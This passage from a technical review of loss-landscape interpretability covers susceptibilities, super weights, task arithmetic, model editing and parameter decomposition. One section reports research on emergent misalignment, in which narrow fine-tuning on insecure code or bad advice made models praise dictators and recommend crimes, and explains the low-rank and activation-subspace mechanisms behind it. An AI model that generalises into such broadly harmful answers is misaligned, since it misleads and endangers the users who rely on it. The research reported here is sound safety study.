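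With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than in the unmodified runs. Unmodified models usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the responses to numbers and word endings and gave the highest loss on the original text, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

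This experiment shows that the selected data control the circuit, which is a stronger result than a correlation. It is less clear how much the susceptibilities contribute, since removing repeated phrases from the loss should discourage a circuit that predicts them. Reweighting tokens chosen by a simple rule, such as the second appearance of any rare pair of words, would be a useful comparison. Measuring enough susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

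### Choosing between two solutions

The other patterning experiment comes closer to the question of distant regions. A transformer is trained to classify strings by whether their parentheses are correctly nested. The training data contain no string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as ")(", so a rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only compares the two counts both fit every training example. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

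Both solutions have zero training loss, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet estimated how 1,024 training examples affected each solution by sampling separately around trained models that used different rules. They then looked for examples with very different effects on the two. These fell into two recognisable types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The measurements predicted that these would raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
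- "Almost equal" strings have two too many parentheses of one kind, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the string as the reverse. The measurements predicted that these would raise the LLC of the counting solution.

Wang and Murfet built a modified dataset with extra strings of each type and trained 100 models on each version of the data. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives no direct evidence about which rule is right.

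| Training data | Change in LLC | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting models, little change for counting models | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Lower for all models, especially nesting models | 49.7% |

*Selecting between two rules, from Wang and Murfet*

Higher accuracy means more models checked the nesting. All 100 models trained on extra "almost nested" strings learned to count instead, as predicted. The extra "almost equal" strings also moved the results in the intended direction. They were expected to do this by making the counting solution more complex, but they made the nesting solution simpler instead.

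Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. They removed 36,600 of the 200,000 original examples to make room for the "almost nested" strings and 67,100 for the "almost equal" ones. The bowl example suggests another possible reason, which is that a susceptibility omits part of the LLC's response to new data, and the omitted part can be as large as the part it includes.

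The experiment is good evidence that one change in the data can shift the balance between two solutions. It doesn't establish that the LLC caused the shift, because the new examples also changed the gradients in every training run. Wang and Murfet likewise treat the link between the posterior and SGD as a hypothesis.

### What the limits rule out

Like LLC estimates, susceptibilities sampled near one trained network miss any competition from distant solutions. Elliott and Murfet illustrate a similar problem with a simulated magnet, a grid of 400 sites whose spins point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They put a wall with a one-site gap down the middle and measured the covariance of one spin with each half of the grid. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the spin's own half reached at least 25 times the covariance with the other half, which revealed the wall.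 Near the temperature at which the whole magnet begins to align, this ratio fell towards 1 and the wall became almost undetectable.

At still lower temperatures, the simulation got stuck with nearly all the spins up or nearly all down, and both covariances fell sharply. A complete sample would include both arrangements, so even widely separated spins would have a large covariance. Elliott and Murfet compare the stuck simulation to sampling around a single trained network.

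The results also depend on the sampler's settings. In the example with weights u and v, a pull of strength γ gives a correlation of −2nβ/(2nβ + γ). Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which would reduce the correlation in this valley from −0.995 to −0.17. Someone reading the samples could easily conclude that the weights were only weakly coupled, even though the landscape was the same. A weaker pull creates a different risk, since Ji and colleagues found that samples from Pythia-1B could move so far that they no longer described the trained model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is still poorly understood how these settings affect susceptibilities. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that estimates from a finite dataset approach the true susceptibilities under suitable conditions, but this does not correct errors made by the sampler.

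The sizes of individual susceptibilities are therefore hard to interpret, and small ones are poor evidence that two parts are independent. Groupings that reappear across training runs, such as the separation of the induction heads from the other heads in layer 1, are more credible. The retraining results are stronger still because they don't depend on the sampler's accuracy. The researchers directly measured how the chosen data changed which heads formed and which parenthesis rule the models learned.

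Results on programs with known internal structure also support the basic method. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) studied simple programs that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few internal states before accepting or rejecting it. They allowed small probabilities of error in each instruction, which turns the set of programs into a continuous parameter space with a loss. They proved that if accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states, certain blocks of the susceptibility matrix have rank at most 2, so two patterns are enough to describe each block.

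Numerical estimates by Snikkers and colleagues also supported the converse, that among 38,019 programs that gave the right answers on a fixed set of strings, only those with separate paths had such low-rank blocks. Since all these programs gave the same answers on those strings, their responses reflect how the computation works and not just what it outputs. Snikkers and colleagues also constructed a small singular example in which susceptibilities detect structure that the Hessian misses.

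## Small weight changes with wide effects on behaviour

In the parenthesis experiments, changing the training data altered how models treated strings that were not in the data. Changing the weights directly can also affect behaviour on a wide range of inputs, even if the change is to one weight out of billions or comes from training on one narrow task. This is coupling in the third sense of distance, which is distance between inputs.

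### Two ways for a change to spread

For example, a network with three weights, g, p and q, could output gpx on the inputs of task A and gqx on the inputs of task B. If all three weights start at 1, both outputs equal x. The weight g represents a computation shared by both tasks, so setting it to zero makes the output zero on both, while setting p to zero affects only task A.

Training on one task can also change the other. Suppose we fine-tune the network, meaning that we train it further, until it outputs 2x on task A, and we use no examples of task B. If the squares of the inputs average 1, the loss is (gp − 2)², with slopes of −2 for g, −2 for p and 0 for q. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves g and p to 1.2, and the output on task B rises to 1.2x. In general, a small training step on task A changes the output f(x) on any other input by about

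−η ∇f(x) · ∇L_A,

where η is the learning rate, ∇L_A lists the slopes of task A's loss and ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output. The behaviour on x changes if these two lists overlap. The overlap can consist of tiny contributions from millions of weights, so this route doesn't need any single crucial weight.

With small steps, training ends at g = p = √2, where the output on task B is about 1.41x. The setting g = 1, p = 2 would fit task A equally well without affecting task B, and g = 2, p = 1 would double both outputs. How far the change spreads therefore depends on where training ends in the valley gp = 2, which the narrow training data don't determine. The endpoint depends on the starting point, the optimizer and which weights we allow to move.

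### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of a shared computation. They set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They measured the model's accuracy on seven standard tests and its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

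| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Remove the super weight, restore its activation | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

*Effects of removing weights, from Yu and colleagues*

The 7,000 weights in the control included some that were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not explain the damage.

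The super weight sits in an early MLP layer, in the matrix that writes the layer's result into the residual stream. Just before this matrix, the layer computes one unusually large value. The super weight multiplies that value and produces a massive activation, an entry in the residual stream far larger than the others. Other researchers had observed that massive activations keep the same position and size regardless of the prompt. Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing the entry, so it persists through the rest of the network. Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%.

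Removing the super weight shifted the model's predictions towards common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

The massive activation explains only part of this effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because the restored model's scores on two of the seven tests match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like an error in the table. On the other five tests, the model regained about 31%.

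In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the effect in five models, using the super weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. They also removed the two largest weights from each of five other models and saw almost no change. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this test shows only that the largest weights in those models are not super weights. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for spikes in activations.

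Subramanian and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B on four-choice science questions while allowing only its "super weights" to change. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran this control only once. Their groups of super weights contained between 100 and 8,192 weights, while Yu and colleagues had listed only two for this model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about large weights in general than about those two. It still shows that training a tiny part of a network can do far more harm than training an equally small part elsewhere.

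*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration at a larger scale, where removing a few experts badly damages a model. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, trace tokens with unusually large activations to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates the layers involved. "Singular" here refers to a matrix's singular values, which are unrelated to singularities of the minimum-loss set.

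### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of narrow training with wide effects is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. Some of the models then praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. In this kind of test, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

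In one control, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the requests said that the flawed code was for a security course. In another, fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Neither fine-tuning in general nor the flawed code itself is therefore enough to explain the effect.

Later results depend heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3 (235 billion weights), showed it with both random seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after training on insecure code in all four families of large models tested. Other data can have stronger effects on smaller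 models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The educational control has also failed in at least one model. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, and between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was framed as educational, between 4.5% and 8.0% of answers were misaligned. The model gave no misaligned answers before this training, so both kinds of training had some effect, but unlike in the original finding, the insecure code did not cause more misalignment than the educational version.

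Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before its alignment measurably declined. The three-weight network does not explain this delay, because its behaviour on task B changes while it is learning task A.

The measured rates also depend on the scoring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the rate for the same answers. The paper describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

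### Misalignment from a single rank-one update

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. In the smallest version, of rank one, a matrix W becomes W + baᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, that means training 19,000 numbers instead of 70 million. If h is the layer's internal representation of an input, the matrix's output changes by

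b(a · h).

The output therefore shifts along the same direction b for every input, by an amount that depends on how much h overlaps with a. If fine-tuning on bad advice produces a direction b that makes answers reckless, it will also make answers reckless for any other question whose h overlaps with a.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* credits two 2025 studies with producing emergent misalignment using a single rank-one adapter, which changes one matrix in one layer. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The effect can depend on which layer is updated. In *emergent misalignment on a budget*, rank-4 and rank-32 updates to single layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had a large effect in layers 21 and 41, a moderate one in layer 31 and almost none in layer 51. All of these updates also made the model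 less coherent.

Training can affect behaviour more widely when it is more restricted. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters in every layer. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% when they trained all the weights.

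They also measured how much of the weight change lay along a direction associated with misaligned answers. For low-rank training on insecure code, the amount was 3.7 times that along a random direction, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. Their explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate solution for insecure code, so it reuses a direction that already exists in the model. This would be like letting only g change in the three-weight network, which would double the output on both tasks.

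This pattern did not appear in the versions of the model with 7 billion and 14 billion weights. Training all the weights of the larger model on bad medical advice still made about 22% of its answers misaligned, so training more weights does not always keep the change in behaviour narrow.

### Whether different tasks share one direction

Nadaf looked for a shared structure in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through the unmodified model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the model's internal activations in the two runs defined a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including medicine and code. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, compared with 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0008 for random ones.

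Two interventions tested whether this structure causes misaligned answers. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the model has a shared mechanism for this kind of behaviour. However, removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so this intervention did not isolate the part that generalises beyond that advice.

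Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found moderate to high overlap between activation changes on training prompts and those on unrelated prompts. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) challenges the idea of a single direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, removing the direction found after training on bad medical advice made the model trained on that advice less misaligned, as expected, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code made the same model more misaligned.

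The format of the data may explain part of the disagreement. Nadaf found very similar activation shifts in three misaligned models, but all three had learned from bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that switching between advice and coding formats substantially reduced misalignment. Training on insecure code may therefore shift activations in a different direction from training on bad advice.

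### Weight disentanglement

If changes for different tasks did not interfere at all, we could learn each task separately and add up the results. Let θ₀ be the original weights and τ_t the change that fine-tuning on task t makes to them. Task arithmetic builds a new model with weights θ₀ + Σ α_t τ_t, where the numbers α_t set the strength of each change. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) introduced weight disentanglement as the condition under which this works. In the notation of *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), the condition is

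f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + α_i τ_i) if x belongs to task i, and f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks.

Each task's weight change must affect the model's outputs only on that task's inputs. Emergent misalignment violates this condition because the model's answers to unrelated questions also change.

Whether the three-weight network satisfies the condition depends on which weights change. If we double the output on task A by changing only p, and on task B by changing only q, adding both changes doubles the output on each task. If ordinary training also moves g, each change raises g by about 0.41. Adding both then gives g = 1.83 and p = q = 1.41, so the output on each task is about 2.59 times the original instead of the intended twice.

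Part of this excess comes from the second-order interaction between weight changes. Replacing the network with its linear approximation around θ₀ removes that part. But disentanglement also requires each task's weight change to be orthogonal to the output's gradient with respect to the weights on every other task's inputs. Here the change for task B raises g, which affects task A even in the linear approximation.

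The 2023 study measured a disentanglement error in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The error was small near the original weights, which helps explain why task arithmetic works better after short training with small learning rates. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports that fine-tuning only the attention modules preserved disentanglement over a wider range of strengths.

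*MorphAct* (2026) reports a more recent test of interference between tasks, using a robot-control model with 65 tasks. Each trial consisted of one gradient step on a batch from one task, followed by loss measurements on all the others. Every step reduced the loss on its own batch, by 2.38% on average, but raised the loss on between 22 and 46 of the other 64 tasks, with a median of 32. These counts don't measure how much worse the tasks got, but they show that an ordinary training step on one task can affect many others.

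Nadaf's misaligned models fail the condition in a more specific way. Training on bad financial advice raised the log-probability of misaligned medical answers, relative to aligned ones, by 51. Training on bad medical advice raised the same measure for financial answers by only 11, so the strength of the transfer depended on its direction. Nadaf also added together the weight changes from four kinds of harmful training. Three of the four changes, applied alone, each raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than the sum did. Changes that share machinery can therefore interfere with each other as well as reinforce each other.

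### Side effects of correcting single facts

Model editing tries to make the narrowest possible change, such as correcting one fact without retraining the model. Many methods add a low-rank update to an MLP matrix. A rank-one update shifts the matrix's output by b(a · h) for an input h. This shift should be large when the model processes the relevant fact and zero otherwise, but unrelated inputs rarely have exactly zero overlap with a. An unrelated input with 2% of the intended overlap receives 2% of the intended shift. One such edit may do no noticeable harm, but after 100 such edits with independent directions, the unwanted shifts would typically add up to about 20% of the size of one intended shift.

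*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that editing can improve factual accuracy but significantly impair summarisation, question answering and reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. It attributes the damage to weight changes that are too large and overfit the new facts. A method that limits these changes reduced the side effects while keeping more than 94% of the editing performance.

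Repeated edits do more damage. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that the editing method MEND significantly harmed the general abilities of LLaMA-2 7B after 20 edits. With the methods tested, performance declined slowly at first and then faster. Independent shifts alone would not cause this acceleration, because their combined size grows only as the square root of the number of edits. The paper's explanation is that editing raises the condition number of the edited weight matrix, the ratio between the most and the least it can stretch an input, and this makes the model more sensitive to each further edit. Limiting this growth kept performance close to the original after 100 edits with another method, MEMIT.

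These tests are from 2024, so they don't show how well current editing methods work. The problem of overlap is one reason researchers try to split a network into separable weight components before editing it by hand.

### Shared machinery without a singularity

These wide effects do not require a singularity. In the three-weight network, both tasks originally have zero loss along the curve p = q = 1/g, which has no crossings or cusps. Removing g still ruins both tasks, and fine-tuning on task A still changes task B. A singularity can also exist without these effects. If task A used its own two-weight network and the right answer were zero, its minimum-loss set would have a crossing, but changing those two weights could not affect task B.

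Super weights are especially poor evidence of degeneracy, because setting one to zero raises the loss enormously. Zeroing a super weight is also a large change, so the result does not show whether the minimum-loss set is smooth near the trained model.

Emergent misalignment is more plausibly linked to degeneracy, since many weight settings can fit the narrow data equally well, as in the valley gp = 2. Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of adapter ranks suggests that the training method helps determine which kind of solution a real model reaches. But there are many solutions to choose from because the data is narrow, and this can happen even in an entirely smooth valley.

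Nadaf tested whether the original model's loss is flat along the weight directions involved in misalignment, which would let fine-tuning move the weights freely along them. The test measured how a loss on the model's behaviour rises with distance s along each direction. At an ordinary quadratic minimum the rise is proportional to s², and at a flatter minimum the exponent is higher. The measured exponent was 2.001 for the misalignment directions and 2.002 for random ones, while a test case built to be flat gave 4.00. The total curvature along the misalignment directions was also about seven times that along the random ones, so in this model the loss curved unusually sharply along them.

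That result does not rule out flat directions elsewhere among the model's 14 billion weights. A higher exponent would not have proved a singularity either. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has a smooth valley, but moving from (1, 1) along the straight line (1 + s, 1 − s) raises the loss by exactly s⁴, because the valley curves away from the line.

Sudden changes during training are also weak evidence. Rao and colleagues looked for a previously reported turn in the adapter's direction at the onset of misalignment. They saw a spike near step 200 in the first phase of training, but it did not match the changes in behaviour and did not recur in later phases. They also found that 40 safe examples could reverse misalignment, but this effect mostly disappeared once the safe and harmful answers had similar lengths.

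To attribute a wide effect to a singularity, researchers would need to compare networks with the same shared computations but different singularities, and show that the spread of the effect differs between them. The experiments on super weights, emergent misalignment and model editing did not include this comparison.

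## Removing degeneracy and splitting a network into separable weight components

When many weight settings compute the same function, a pattern in the weights may only reflect which of those settings training happened to reach. To address this, researchers who want to reverse-engineer a network have tried either describing it in terms that stay the same across equivalent settings or splitting the weights into parts and checking which parts the network needs for each input.

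### Arbitrary choices inside an attention head

An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix V and later multiplies the result by an output matrix O. Only the product OV affects the rest of the network. Suppose that both matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, so the head's two internal values are x₁ and x₂. Now change the matrices to

V = [1 1; 0 1] and O = [1 −1; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The product is still the identity, but the first internal value has become x₁ + x₂. Someone who examined V alone might conclude that the head had learned to add two features, although O immediately subtracts x₂ again.

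This choice does not affect the product OV, its rank, its singular values, or the directions that the head reads from and writes to. It changes the individual entries of V and O, so those entries are a poor guide to what the head computes. Queries and keys have the same freedom, and in their case the attention scores are safe to interpret.

Every transformer has these symmetries, so researchers know to allow for them. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that trained networks also have degeneracy that depends on what they have learned, and that this degeneracy hides the structure of their computation.

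### Behavioural loss and effective parameters

The training loss is not ideal for counting this degeneracy, because different functions can have the same loss. Suppose a model with parameters a and b outputs a on one example and b on another, and both correct answers are zero. The settings (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same average squared error, 12.5, but give different outputs. The LLC also requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss, and researchers often study networks that have not reached one.

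Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare each weight setting θ with the trained network θ*, using what they call the behavioural loss:

L_B(θ) = average over training inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

This loss is zero only if the two networks agree on every training input, and θ* is a minimum by definition. The loss does not measure whether they agree on other inputs. Weight decay helps with this by pushing towards zero any weights that the network does not use on the training data.

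A trained network also contains small imperfections that a useful description should ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure how the low-loss volume V(ε) shrinks at a chosen tolerance ε, instead of taking ε to zero. The idea came from Vaintrob, whose criticism of the usual limit it partly answers. They define the effective parameter count as

N_eff(ε) = 2 × d log V(ε) / d log ε.

For the valley ab = 1, the count is 1 when the tolerance ε is small, because only one of the two directions affects the loss. The count can also depend on ε. For the single-weight loss 0.01w² + w⁴, it is about 0.52 at ε = 0.01, where the quartic term dominates, and 0.99 at ε = 10⁻⁶, where the quadratic term dominates. There is no general rule for choosing ε, but one suggestion is the typical difference between networks trained from different random seeds.

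### Three sources of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three features of a network's internal activity that leave its weights free to vary. They don't claim the list is complete.

Dependent activations are the simplest source of degeneracy. If two neurons always have equal outputs on the training data, as duplicated neurons do, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other leaves the training loss unchanged. If their layer feeds a layer of 50 neurons, each such dependence creates 50 free directions in parameter space, one for each receiving neuron.

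Dependent gradients among the receiving neurons also make the Hessian flat in some directions. For example, if the network's output depends only on the sum of the inputs to two later neurons, weight can move between the connections that feed them. One such dependence among the 50 receiving neurons gives 100 flat directions, one for each sending neuron. Higher-order terms may still make the loss rise along those directions.

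The remaining source is ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same training examples. When these neurons are on, they act as a linear layer, so one layer can mix their outputs and the next can undo the mixing, as in the attention head above. A block of three such neurons typically provides nine freedoms: three ordinary rescalings and six ways to mix one neuron into another. Attention heads that always attend to the same positions can be mixed too.

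Exact dependence is rare in real networks. The finite tolerance allows near-dependence to count, provided that the resulting changes in behaviour are small enough.

### Using free directions to remove interactions

Bushnaq and colleagues prove that when degeneracy comes from dependent activations or synchronised neurons, a better choice of coordinates makes the network's connections sparser. Each degree of freedom from these two sources, apart from ordinary rescaling, can be used to set at least one interaction between adjacent layers to zero.

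Suppose three neurons satisfy h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every example, and a neuron in the next layer computes 4h₁ + 5h₂ + 2h₃. This equals 6h₁ + 7h₂, so we can change the three weights to 6, 7 and 0 without changing the result. Doing the same for every neuron in the next layer disconnects h₃.

Synchronised neurons allow a change of coordinates instead. Suppose that all inputs are positive and two neurons compute

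h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Both inputs affect both neurons, but h₁ − h₂ equals x₁ and 2h₂ − h₁ equals x₂. Describing the layer by these two combinations uses the two freedoms to mix the neurons and removes two of the four interactions.

The proof applies these steps layer by layer, from input to output, and shows that the change of coordinates preserves the zeros gained from dependent activations. It covers fully connected ReLU networks with exact dependence. The count also leaves out interactions that arise from neurons switching on and off. If synchronised neurons are sometimes off, each input can help switch the whole block on or off, even where the corresponding weight is zero.

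### Whether modular networks are more degenerate

A network is modular if its parts interact strongly internally and weakly with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues give a heuristic argument that such networks tend to be more degenerate.

Suppose one module has three free directions and another has two. If the modules are completely separate, moving along a free direction in one doesn't affect the other, so all five can vary together. If the second module takes a variable from the first as input, some movements in the first will change that input, and the five directions may no longer all be free together. The crossing in the landscape a²b² is an extreme example. Either parameter can vary alone there without changing the loss, but not both together, so the effective parameter count is 1 instead of 0.

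Only movements that leave every shared variable unchanged are certain to combine. If the shared variables impose independent and equally strict constraints, the number of freedoms lost through a connection of weight w is proportional to

1 − 2 log w / log ε

for weights between √ε and 1. At ε = 0.0001, a weight of 1 has the full cost, a weight of 0.1 has half, and a weight of 0.01 has none. Two connections of 0.1 therefore cost as much as one of 1. This suggests looking for modules by minimising the sum of the logarithms of the connections between them.

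The argument assumes the weights between modules are fixed, so it leaves out any freedoms that appear when those weights change. Coupling can also create degeneracy, as in the valley ab = 1. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they cannot conclude that modular networks reliably have fewer effective parameters. They cite a 2021 finding by Daniel Filan and others that trained image classifiers were more modular than comparable random networks, but this doesn't show that degeneracy caused the modularity.

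### The interaction basis

The proof's procedure is awkward to use when dependence is only approximate, so the same team proposed a more practical change of coordinates, called the interaction basis. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that compares each layer with the next. Working backwards from the output, the method performs two steps in each layer:

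1. Find the directions in which the activations vary, discard those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Find how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, discard those with almost no effect, and align the axes with the strongest effects.

If the layers are linear, each direction then affects exactly one direction in the next layer, but the method doesn't guarantee this for nonlinear layers.

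Bushnaq and colleagues compared these coordinates with ordinary principal components in four networks. In a transformer trained on modular addition and a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the new coordinates were better at isolating the directions that mattered for the computation, and the classifier's interactions became sparser. In two language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small, interactions were sparser in some cases but still fairly dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret. The researchers concluded that the method in that form was not applicable to large language models.

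One likely reason is that a basis can't contain more directions than the layer has dimensions. Language models may represent more features than that, much as the toy model of superposition stores six inputs in two numbers. A single set of axes for the whole dataset also can't show that different inputs use different parts of the network.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions. It writes the trained weights as a sum of as many components as needed, and searches for a small subset that is enough for each input. A network may have many more free directions on one input than on the whole dataset, because most of what it has learned is irrelevant to that input.

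The earliest of these methods was attribution-based parameter decomposition, from 2025. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) describes it as a search for components that add up to the original weights and are simpler than the whole network. For each input, the method keeps the few components with the largest estimated influence and requires them to reproduce the original output. It needs a lot of computing resources because each component is as large as the network itself.

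Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, made the pieces smaller and tested them by partly removing random combinations of them. Researchers applied it mainly to toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added removals chosen to do as much damage as possible and applied the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete small language model.

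VPD approximates each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Subcomponent c, like a rank-one fine-tuning update, writes along the direction U_c in proportion to V_c · h, where h is the layer's internal representation. Δ is whatever the subcomponents do not capture. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

A second neural network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, VPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

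m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays in full, while one with g = 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. Δ always has an importance of 0. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- **Random reconstruction:** the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs when r is random.
- **Adversarial reconstruction:** the same divergence when an optimizer chooses r to make it as large as possible.
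- **Importance:** a penalty on the values of g, which keeps the number of necessary subcomponents small.
- **Frequency:** an extra penalty on subcomponents that are necessary on many tokens, which encourages VPD to split one that does two unrelated jobs.
- **Remainder:** the average squared size of the entries of Δ.

### Why every combination matters

Suppose that the output on some input is 5 + 3u − 3v, where u and v are the masks of two subcomponents. Removing only the subcomponent with mask u lowers the output from 5 to 2. Removing both leaves the output at 5, which would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

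Redundant parts cause the opposite mistake, because removing them one at a time hides their joint effect, as it would have for the attention heads in Pythia-1B.

VPD should rule out both cases, because it is designed to keep the output the same for every combination of u and v between 0 and 1. If it succeeds, the parts marked as unimportant have no effect on the output for that input, separately or jointly. This is a stronger condition than a zero in the Hessian, which describes only infinitesimal changes, because the output for that input stays the same across a whole box of weight settings, with the trained weights at one corner.

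The requirement does not apply to subcomponents marked as important, since their masks are fixed at 1. In the two-weight network, both weights are necessary for the output abx, so VPD could mark both as important without separating their effects.

Robustness to every combination would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents is enough for input A and another is enough for input B, the two sets together should give the right output on both, because the subcomponents added for B are among those that can be present or absent on A.

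### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on text from the Pile. They used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, 205 were active at each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

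| What remains in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents masked at random, as in training | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

*Cross-entropy on held-out text, from Bushnaq and colleagues (2026)*

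The last column gives the share of pretraining the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. Keeping only the active subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, so the model typically assigns about 20% less probability to the correct next token. That is a fairly good reconstruction from 2.1% of the subcomponents, but it loses most of what the model learned late in training.

VPD performs worse when the removals are chosen adversarially. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the model's output greatly, so VPD has not found fully separable parts.

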